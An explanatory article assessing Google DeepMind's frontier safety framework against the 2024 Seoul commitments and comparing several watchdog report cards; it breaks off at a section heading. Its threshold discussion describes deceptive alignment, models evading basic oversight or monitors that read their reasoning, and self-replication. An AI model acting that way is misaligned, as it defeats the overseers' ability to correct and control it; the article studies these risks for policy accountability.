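# How the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker graded Google DeepMind's frontier safety commitments

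## What did Google promise in Seoul, and what does the Seoul Tracker measure?

The Seoul Tracker is a report card on sixteen technology companies that promised, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, to publish policies for handling the severe risks of their most advanced AI models. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog nonprofit, launched it in February 2025, when the policies were due. The group credited Google's policy with addressing serious dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, but it found every company's risk thresholds vague and gave no company a grade above B-.

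Policies of this kind, called safety frameworks here, were fairly new at the time. In a safety framework, a company writes down in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, how it will test for that, and what it will do if a model reaches that point. Several companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish them.

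The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit and secured the promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai) signed up just before the follow-up summit in Paris. The tracker covers only the original sixteen.

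Google is the listed signatory, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publishes the Frontier Safety Framework. The laboratory treats the promise as its own. In an April 2026 announcement of a partnership in South Korea, Google DeepMind (2026) still referred to "our Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

### The shape of the promise

The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the only commitment with a deadline. The others are ongoing and cover how the companies will build and release models, and the framework is supposed to show how they keep them.

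The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty, regulator or procedure for deciding whether a company has complied, which leaves that judgment to anyone willing to make it. A signatory may revise its approach as the science develops, provided it announces the change publicly and gives its reasons. The commitments apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

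The document lists eight numbered commitments under three headings, which the signatories call outcomes, and a separate set of best practices. The wording below comes from an archived copy in AGORA (2024), a public collection of AI laws and policies.

### Outcome 1: managing risk (commitments I to V)

Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the company's protections work against foreseeable misuse. The company should also consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Independent evaluators, home governments, and other bodies that those governments think suitable could carry out the external evaluations.

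This commitment obliges a company to do less than it first appears to. A company that never let outsiders test a model could argue that it had no external results to consider, or that seeking them was not appropriate in that case. But it is hard to see why the commitment would list three kinds of outside tester if companies were expected to use none of them. A critic and a company can therefore disagree in good faith about what it requires.

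A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, is therefore not a home-government tester for Google, even though Google DeepMind has its main base in London. It would have to count as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government considers suitable.

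Under Commitment II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close a model is to doing so. The Midas Project calls these thresholds "red lines". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them by what a model can do. Companies may also define thresholds by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which a model is used, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.

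In setting its thresholds, a company should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and respect any relevant international agreements that government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

Commitment II doesn't specify where the thresholds should lie. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice modest help towards a biological weapon, and another sets it at a model that does nearly all of the work. Both have set out thresholds, so judging one policy better than the other requires a standard beyond the commitments themselves.

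Under Commitment III, a company explains how it will choose and implement mitigations, the measures that keep risk below the thresholds. Examples include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security to stop thieves from copying unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Under Commitment IV, a company sets out in advance the process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government put this clause near the top of its press release on the day. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares company policies with emergency planning, treats it as a strong advance commitment that puts preventing an emergency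 ahead of the commercial pressure to release.

That seems right about the wording but a little generous about the effect, because the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its own mitigations are good enough. How much a promise to stop at a threshold demands depends on where the threshold is set, which is why so much of the later argument about these policies is about commitment II.

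In Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, to monitor whether their mitigations still work, to add new ones as needed, and to contribute to and take account of emerging standards and science.

### Outcomes 2 and 3: accountability and transparency (commitments VI to VIII)

Under commitment VI, the only one on accountability, companies promise to follow their policies as well as have them. They agree to adhere to commitments I to V and, to that end, to develop and keep reviewing internal governance, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources.

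Under commitment VII, a company provides "public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning commitments I to VI. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, it should share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. The company itself judges whether the commercial exception applies. The commitment also sets no timetable, so a company that publishes its safety results some weeks after releasing a model has missed no stated deadline, even though the public has been using the model without access to those results.

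Commitment VIII commits a company to explaining "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. These actors might be governments, academics, civil society groups or the public. The commitment doesn't require the company to involve any of them, so a company could meet it by truthfully stating that nobody outside takes part.

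### The best practices

Alongside the eight commitments, the companies affirmed that they would implement current best practices in frontier AI safety. The list has eight items:

- internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) for severe and novel threats;
- work towards information sharing;
- cybersecurity and protection against insiders, to keep unreleased model weights safe;
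- incentives for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI;
- a promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses;
- research on the risks that frontier AI poses to society;
- the use of frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges.

Some of this list is soft, but on two points it is firmer than the numbered commitments. It includes external red-teaming without the words "as appropriate", which qualify external evaluation in commitment I, and public reporting of capabilities without the commercial exception in commitment VII. The list therefore gives a critic more direct grounds than commitments I to VIII for arguing that a company broke its word over a missing model card (the document published with a model that reports its capabilities, limits and safety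 tests). The company's best reply would be that the list also gives no date and does not specify how much detail a report must contain.

### The Midas Project and its report card

The Midas Project began in early 2024. It is funded by public donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. It is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, a story some AI experts use to warn about powerful systems with badly specified goals. On its home page, the Midas Project says it favours technology in general but distrusts the way a few companies make decisions about AI in private.

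The Midas Project campaigns as well as doing research. When it finds a company backtracking on a safety policy, it documents the gap and then publicly presses for a correction, with the help of employees, customers and allied groups. That is a reason to separate the parts of its work that anyone can check, such as whether the company published a framework by 10 February, from the parts that rest on its judgement, but not a reason to discount the parts that can be checked.

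Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, announced the tracker on the discussion forum LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum on the first day of the Paris summit. The organization followed with a press release on 19 February (Midas Project, 2025).

The Midas Project's tracker judges each company in two ways. A verdict records whether the company fulfilled its promise, fulfilled it in part, or left it unfulfilled, and a letter grade from A to F rates how good its policy is. A company could fulfil the whole promise and still, in the group's opinion, have a mediocre policy. By the group's count, six of the sixteen companies publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, but the best grade any company received was a B-.

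The fulfilment verdict covers only the public record. Commitment VII lets a company give sensitive details to its home government in private, and an outside watchdog cannot see or credit those disclosures.

### Five components, eight commitments

On its home page, the Midas Project says the checklist behind the fulfilment verdict has "five key components", but doesn't list them there. It describes the pledge they belong to as one to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies. This description is narrower than the full set of commitments, since red lines are the subject of commitments I to IV, which cover testing the model, setting thresholds, planning mitigations and deciding what to do if a model reaches a threshold.

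The five components may be commitments I to V, which the signatories group together in commitment VI by promising to adhere to them. But the matching number is weak evidence, because the five components could also combine several commitments or split one up, and could therefore cover transparency or accountability.

The findings that the Midas Project reported support the same conclusion as its description. Its general complaint, that risk thresholds were "vague and non-comprehensive", falls under commitment II. It praised Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the range of dangers their policies address: misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. This praise concerns which risks a company assesses, so it falls under commitments I and II. The press release contains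 no findings on AI-generated images, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, or the other best practices.

So it is safest to read a fulfilment verdict as a judgement on whether a company published a policy with the expected parts. It is not a score on all eight commitments, and it offers little basis for conclusions about the best practices. A company could earn a good verdict in February 2025 and still release a model without a model card in March.

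### How seriously to take the grades

In the launch post, Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. He invited feedback from anyone who found a result surprising or thought the report card had missed something important. He also planned to keep updating it as companies released or changed their policies, so a grade may change after someone reads it.

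The qualification about evidence of implementation matters a lot because some of the policies were only days old at the deadline, and there was hardly any conduct to compare them with. The early grades had to be based mainly on the documents.

Even judged on the documents alone, compliance and quality were both much worse than Johnston had hoped. Supporters of voluntary frameworks often expect companies to compete to be the safest, or to try out different practices so that governments can later write the best into law. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour to support the first expectation. On the second, he thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

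Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It explained that some mitigations do society much less good if only one company applies them. That is a fair point about securing model weights, for example, which helps less if a rival's equally dangerous weights are easy to steal. But under commitment IV, a signatory promises not to deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below the threshold, whatever its rivals do. In a comment on LessWrong, tylerjohnston asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfills a commitment or is closer to a statement of what the company expects to do.

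## How did the tracker grade Google, and on what evidence?

The Midas Project apparently decided that Google had kept its promise, even with its disclaimer. A secondary listing of the tracker's results marks Google's commitment as "Fulfilled". The Midas Project announced that no company had scored above a B- and that six had received an F, but neither source shows which letter grade Google received.

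The Midas Project praised Google's coverage of biological and cyber misuse, model autonomy and deceptive alignment, but complained that every company's thresholds were vague and incomplete. Anyone can check these judgments against Google's nine-page policy.

### The two versions of the framework

Google published the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the UK government released the Seoul commitments. The company described that version as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. The tracker judged version 2.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which came out on 4 February 2025, six days before the deadline.

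In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, provided a useful baseline for the comparison by noting which companies already met each of the eight commitments. Stein-Perlman wrote these notes quickly from memory and invited corrections. They listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies that had done much at all. But Stein-Perlman had also written a critique titled *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*.

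### Commitment I: which risks, and how often to test

In the first version, Google covered four kinds of risk: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (the danger that a model speeds up AI progress beyond what society can handle). Not all critics objected to the narrow focus on biology. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on that version, called biological threats scarier than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones because they scale and because an AI could probably help with them more easily, but it said companies should still check for the others.

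Version 2.0 covers all four types of CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Google kept cybersecurity and AI research, and added a section on deceptive alignment, which it defines as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The Seoul commitments don't mention that risk, so Google went further here than it had promised.

The credit for autonomy is less straightforward. In version 2.0, Google removed autonomy as a separate risk domain, along with its threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. It explained in a footnote that the new section on deceptive alignment covers most of the advanced risk. That grouping is reasonable, but a model could spread itself at a criminal's request without deceiving anyone. Google said this kind of misuse needs no extra safeguards at release and only fairly modest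 security.

Version 2.0 is weaker on the frequency of testing. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power. A sixfold increase very roughly means a model two to two and a half times larger. Google also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training. To leave a margin of safety, it would design the tests so that a model would pass them and set off the warning at least one such interval before reaching a Critical Capability Level.

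Stein-Perlman objected that this schedule was an aim, not a commitment. In version 2.0 Google dropped both figures and wrote that it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any model that might represent an exceptional jump in capability. An outsider could at least have asked Google whether it had met the old schedule.

Google's practice in 2024 was better than its promises. Stein-Perlman thought that Google and Anthropic were both doing good risk assessment for dangerous capabilities. Google was weaker on outside testing. It had given UK AISI access to its Gemini model before release, but only to a version with safety training and filters. Testing only that version reveals little about what the model could do if someone removed the protections.

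### Commitment II: the thresholds

To set a Critical Capability Level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 2.0 has seven of these levels. For five of them, Google recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights, using a scale from the research organization RAND on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers.

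| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Google's recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Significantly help an actor with few resources towards a mass-casualty attack | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 tools | RAND level 2 |
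| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | RAND level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | RAND level 4, across the whole field |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
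| Instrumental reasoning 2 | Do the same even when a monitor reads its output | None yet; Google is researching it |

The Midas Project's complaint about vagueness is fair, but it fits some thresholds better than others. Experts could use evidence to argue about whether a model meets the standard of "tenfold, compared with 2024 tools". The equivalent threshold in May 2024 was a model that could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, so Google had made real progress there. The CBRN threshold, however, depends on the words "significantly" and "substantial", which Google did not quantify.

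A harder problem is that Google didn't say publicly which test results would count as reaching a threshold. Stein-Perlman had pointed out in 2024 that Google and OpenAI described their thresholds in general terms but hadn't specified tests and pass marks for them, while Anthropic had largely done so for one of its own. In version 2.0, Google promised to define an "alert threshold" for its tests but didn't give any. Commitment II says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google could presumably do that privately, but nobody else could do it from the document.

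The complaint about incompleteness is also valid. The first version had two biological thresholds, one for helping non-experts develop known threats and one for helping people with at least a doctorate develop new ones. Google replaced them with a single threshold covering actors with few resources. It might still cover a skilled biologist working alone, but it wouldn't cover a well-funded laboratory, even though a new pathogen from such a laboratory could be the worst case.

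Commitment II also calls for an explanation of each threshold, specific examples and advice from trusted outsiders. Google explained its general method and gave short examples in footnotes, such as a self-replicating agent for the CBRN threshold. In the first version, Google explained why each capability would be dangerous, but in version 2.0 the reasons next to each threshold are mostly about why it recommends a particular security level. Google's record on outside advice improved. METR was the only outside organization it thanked by name in 2024, while in 2025 it thanked seven, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. None of them is part of the US government, Google's home government. The commitment asks for home-government input only "as appropriate", so its absence is a shortcoming rather than a clear breach.

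### Commitments III and IV: one threshold from definition to response

The CBRN threshold is a good example of the whole process. Suppose Google is training a new model and wants to know whether someone with little money or equipment could use it to cause mass casualties, compared with what that person could do without generative AI.

Google first runs its early warning evaluations. It gives the model tools and supporting software, so that the test reflects what a determined user could get out of it. The alert threshold is below the real one, so a model that reaches it may not be dangerous yet. Google then works out how close the model is to the real threshold, with help from internal and external experts "as needed", and writes a response plan. A corporate council reviews and approves the plan.

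The plan would normally have two parts. One is security for the weights, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards. Google recommends only RAND level 2 here because it considers actors with few resources unlikely to manage a theft. This reasoning seems a little hasty, since a better-equipped thief could steal the weights and post them online, where people with few resources could download them. Google itself noted that a leak could be highly damaging.

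The other part is protection in the released product. Google develops safeguards, such as further safety training and filters that detect misuse, and tests how robust they are. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. The model goes on general release only after a council accepts the safety case. Google updates the case afterwards as red-teaming finds new weaknesses.

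This is a considerable advance on Google's position in May 2024. Stein-Perlman found then that Google had not directly committed to any mitigation, only to making a plan once it saw warning signs. Google DeepMind had described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but had left matching them to thresholds for later. Version 2.0 matches a security level to every misuse threshold and applies the safety-case process to all of them.

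Google gave up some detail in exchange. The old security levels listed concrete measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations for staff with access to the weights. The new version adopts RAND's general principles but explicitly not its concrete benchmarks, because Google expected the measures to change. One level of the old scheme also included monitoring and logging of large-scale use inside the company. The new review applies to "general availability", which Google defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Under that wording, Google could use a model internally, or offer it to a limited group, before any council had accepted a safety case.

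The policy falls furthest short on Commitment IV, which covers what happens if the safeguards aren't good enough. In 2024 Google wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or else add protocols such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model crossed a threshold unprotected. In version 2.0 the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". This change matters less than it seems to for general release, because the safety-case rule can still block it, but no such rule covers continued development. Yet the signatories promised in Seoul not to develop *or* deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below the threshold.

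The last row of the table covers a model that could undermine human control even under monitoring. Google had no mitigation for this case, so the Seoul promise would seem to require it to stop if a model reached that point. In the framework, Google DeepMind wrote only that it was actively researching the problem.

A verdict of "Fulfilled" is therefore easy to defend if it means that Google published a policy with the expected parts on time, but harder to defend for commitment IV, where Google described a process but left out the firm promise to stop.

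### Commitments V to VIII: governance, disclosure and outsiders

Stein-Perlman didn't assess commitments V and VI, calling them "too meta to evaluate". That description roughly fits commitment V, the promise to keep improving. Google listed areas for future work, including better estimates of what different attackers could get out of its models, and wrote that it should review its mitigations periodically. It was also unusually frank in acknowledging that security and safeguards might not be enough for models that accelerate AI research, because society's institutions would also have to adapt.

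There is more evidence on commitment VI, which covers governance. The first version of Google's framework had no section on it. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how Google is carrying out the framework. Google didn't explain which council decides when, or what happens if they disagree, and all three are part of the company whose release is at stake.

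Google offered the least on commitment VII, public transparency. Under its framework's disclosure section, Google *aims* to share information with appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and where sharing would help the development of safe AI. This doesn't cover a model that reached the threshold but had adequate safeguards. Google didn't promise anywhere in the framework to publish its test results or to announce that a model had reached a threshold.

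Google did publish some of this material anyway. Stein-Perlman noted in 2024 that Google had released its dangerous-capability tests and their results for recent models without having committed to do so. In the same month as version 2.0, Google also issued its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which describes how the company governs, measures and manages AI risks in general. But it is easier for a company to stop publishing voluntarily than to break a commitment, and this became important when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks later.

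Commitment VIII asks companies only to explain how outsiders take part, if they do. In 2024 Google wrote that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. In version 2.0 it wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a threshold. Google repeated that passage in April 2025 in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe their AI safety practices. It also reported there that it uses both internal and external red teams.

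The document gives only a limited explanation of the role of outsiders. Outside testing is at Google's discretion, and the acknowledgements list who commented on the policy. The document doesn't explain whether outsiders check that Google follows the policy, which commitment VIII specifically mentions. The only review of that kind it describes is by Google's own council.

### The clause about other companies

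In February 2025, Google added the disclaimer that troubled Johnston. It lets Google's adoption of its protocols depend on what other companies do, and the first version had nothing like it.

Johnston, commenting on LessWrong as tylerjohnston, asked sarcastically whether the Seoul text had a passage letting companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse. He compared Google's clause with a Meta clause that limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable". In his view, wording like Meta's means that a company will act when it is in its interest, which is also true of companies without any policy. Johnston saw some value in companies publishing their intentions, and asked only that they label them as intentions.

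There is a further argument that the clause leaves the commitment without force. A promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most when a company has the most to lose by keeping it, which is when a competitor is about to release something similar with fewer precautions. The clause would let Google out of its promise in that situation. Google also wrote that its mitigations would only be effective for society if "all relevant organizations" provided similar protection. By the Midas Project's count, ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, so Google could have pointed to other companies' failures almost immediately if it had wanted to use the clause.

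Still, Google has a serious reason for the clause, which is that some mitigations achieve little unless other companies adopt them too. Someone who wants an AI's help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model is easiest to steal or misuse. Mitigations can also be a large burden. Google recommended RAND level 4 security for a model that could automate AI research, despite what it called potentially substantial "innovation costs", and stressed that the whole field must take this on.

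Google's reason justifies much less than the clause covers. Google argued that "certain mitigations" lose much of their value if others don't adopt them, but it made its adoption of "the protocols described in this Framework" conditional, and those include testing, internal review and disclosure to governments. Google and the authorities learn something useful from testing a model whatever other companies do. The argument is also weaker for deceptive alignment. An attacker can switch to a less protected model, but a model that escapes its developer's control adds a separate danger, and monitoring that model reduces the danger even if a rival monitors nothing. Google wrote that effective mitigation there requires safeguards on all sufficiently capable systems, but that is true only of removing the risk entirely.

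The clause is a standing condition that lets Google depart from its policy without revising it. A company that revises its policy has to give its reasons at the time, when people can judge them against the facts. In Google's defence, the clause uses the word "may", and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The clause could therefore be read as early and honest notice of a possible change. Still, a clause limited to the most burdensome security levels would have fitted Google's argument and left the rest of the policy intact.

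Such conditions have since spread. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the review panel found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or removed pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a threshold, and that some newer policies made action depend on what competitors did.

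## How did Google compare with other companies?

Google was one of six companies in the tracker's top group. The secondary listing marks Google as "Fulfilled", along with Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides the other ten companies into four that partly complied and six that fell short.

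In its press release, the Midas Project named only three of the ten companies: Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Of the ten, only Cohere, Meta, Naver and xAI were on METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks. The other six had published no framework, ten months after the deadline. Those numbers match ITU's, so the table uses this as the likely split.

| Verdict | Companies | Letter grade |
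|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic B-, the highest grade; none of the others above B- |
| Partly fulfilled (inferred) | Cohere, Meta, Naver, xAI | None above B- |
| Unfulfilled (inferred) | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Probably the six Fs |

If the six Fs went to the six companies without a policy, Google's grade was between a D and a B-. ITU says the top group "fully met the commitments", but that is an overstatement because the assessment covered five components.

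### What separated the groups

The companies at the bottom ranked there because they had no policy to grade. It is less clear what separated a fulfilled promise from a partly fulfilled one. Meta published its framework in the same week as Google, so publishing on time can't have been enough. An escape clause doesn't explain the difference either, since Johnston objected to one in each policy. The Midas Project didn't say in its release which component Meta had missed.

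Meta's text is better than Google's in at least one respect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, praised Meta for setting out concrete threat scenarios and the chain of events that could lead to each catastrophe. In one scenario, an AI carries out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network without human help. The researchers also found more detail in Meta's plans for monitoring models after release. Google's lead over Meta is therefore the part of the tracker's ranking with the least public evidence behind it.

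The difference between Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much clearer. Google published a finished policy in February 2025, while xAI published an eight-page draft. The draft covered xAI's safety priorities, benchmark tests and approach to releasing models, but it applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing.

In its draft safety policy, xAI gave itself three months to produce a final version. The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline passed in May 2025 without one. TechCrunch reported the lapse, and the technology blog 512 Pixels quoted TechCrunch's story in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*.

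The final version came out in August, a month after xAI released its Grok 4 model. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests were above those thresholds. xAI had also committed in the draft to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in the final version it wrote only that it may show vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

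This is a good reason to give a draft only partial credit, since a company can drop its most demanding parts before they apply to a model. But xAI's draft was better than Google's finished policy in one respect, because an outsider could compare Grok 4's test results with xAI's thresholds, whereas Google had published no pass marks for its own tests.

Anthropic received the same verdict as Google and had the best letter grade. The SaferAI researchers' comparison of later versions of the two companies' policies suggests where Anthropic was stronger. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic named an executive responsible for carrying it out, gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches, and promised an outside review roughly once a year. The review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe. Anthropic also promised to tell the US government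 if a model needed stronger protections than the existing standard.

Google had nothing comparable on outside review. Its governance text also seems to have become less specific. Version 2.0 named three councils, but Stelling and colleagues found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" in the version they scored.

### How other graders rank Google

Three other assessments scored the same companies. SaferAI scores the text of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more broadly, in reports that include its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the following winter's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Academics at Brown, Harvard and Stanford examined an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025),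 scored the sixteen companies that had signed them.

| Assessment | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2025 | 1.76 (C-) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | 2.08 (C) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 2.01 (C) | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | 20% | 34% | 33% |
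| Wang and colleagues (White House commitments) | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Every grader places Google behind both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their agreement is real evidence, but they all rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company that does good work in private would score badly with all of them. Google's scores of 20% and 76.7% are not comparable because they come from different questions and very different standards.

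#### SaferAI: the text of the policy

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries with long experience of managing severe risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for something the company doesn't mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A score of 25% means the company partly addressed the criterion but gave little detail. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

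Google scored 20%, which put it fifth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Meta. No company scored well. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 51%. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which makes it possible to see where Google lost ground:

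| Group of criteria | Google | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks (security and safeguards) | 27% | 41% | 20% | 5% |
| Governance | 11% | 49% | 15% | 16% |

Google and Anthropic have similar scores for identifying risks and the same score for analysing them. Governance accounts for about two-thirds of the 14-point gap between their overall scores. Only Google covered all four risk areas SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, AI research and harmful manipulation. Version 2.0 of Google's framework had no section on manipulation, so SaferAI scored a later version than the one the Midas Project graded.

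The one-point difference between Meta and Google is too small to mean much, especially as the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The scores differ more from those of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, which gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope, since other graders count safety research and model cards, where Google does better, while SaferAI counts only the framework, where Google relies more on discretionary wording.

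#### The AI Safety Index: policy and conduct together

Only four of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index concern safety frameworks. The rest cover risk assessment, current harms, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", meaning a company's preparation for AI that could escape human control. The overall score uses the American grade-point scale, on which a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

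Google's grades ranged from B- for information sharing to D for existential safety. Its safety framework got a C, while Anthropic's got a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The institute's ranking of frameworks agrees with the tracker's rather than SaferAI's, though Google's margin over Meta is again small.

Google improved between the summer and winter of 2025 and then slipped slightly, keeping its C in 2026 by a hundredth of a point. OpenAI's score also fell only slightly, by three hundredths of a point, but that lowered its grade from C+ to C, so the scores are a better guide to change than the letters. Lower-ranked companies moved more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

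Google ranks near the top partly because some other companies do so little. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer warned that even these three usually didn't explain how a given test related to the risk.

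#### The White House commitments: evidence of practice

The White House study is older and concerns a different promise, but it is relevant to Seoul because the eight White House commitments cover the same subjects as the eight best practices in the Seoul text. The tracker's verdict offers little evidence on those practices.

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, compared with 25 for OpenAI, 24 for Anthropic, and an average of 16 across all the companies.

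Five of Google's seven misses can be identified from the published results:

- It had no arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.
- Its red-teaming didn't demonstrably cover every risk that the commitment lists. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met this indicator.
- It met only one of the three indicators on protecting model weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two.
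- It had no qualifying programme to help citizens understand AI, and neither did anyone else.

Google earned a point that both its main rivals missed, for giving its trust and safety teams a real role before products launch. Inflection AI was the only other company to earn it.

A high score here is easier to get than one from SaferAI. One public example of a relevant step was often enough, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The method could also be too harsh, because a company that did the work without publishing evidence got no credit, even though most of the White House commitments don't require publication.

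### Why the same company can pass and score 20%

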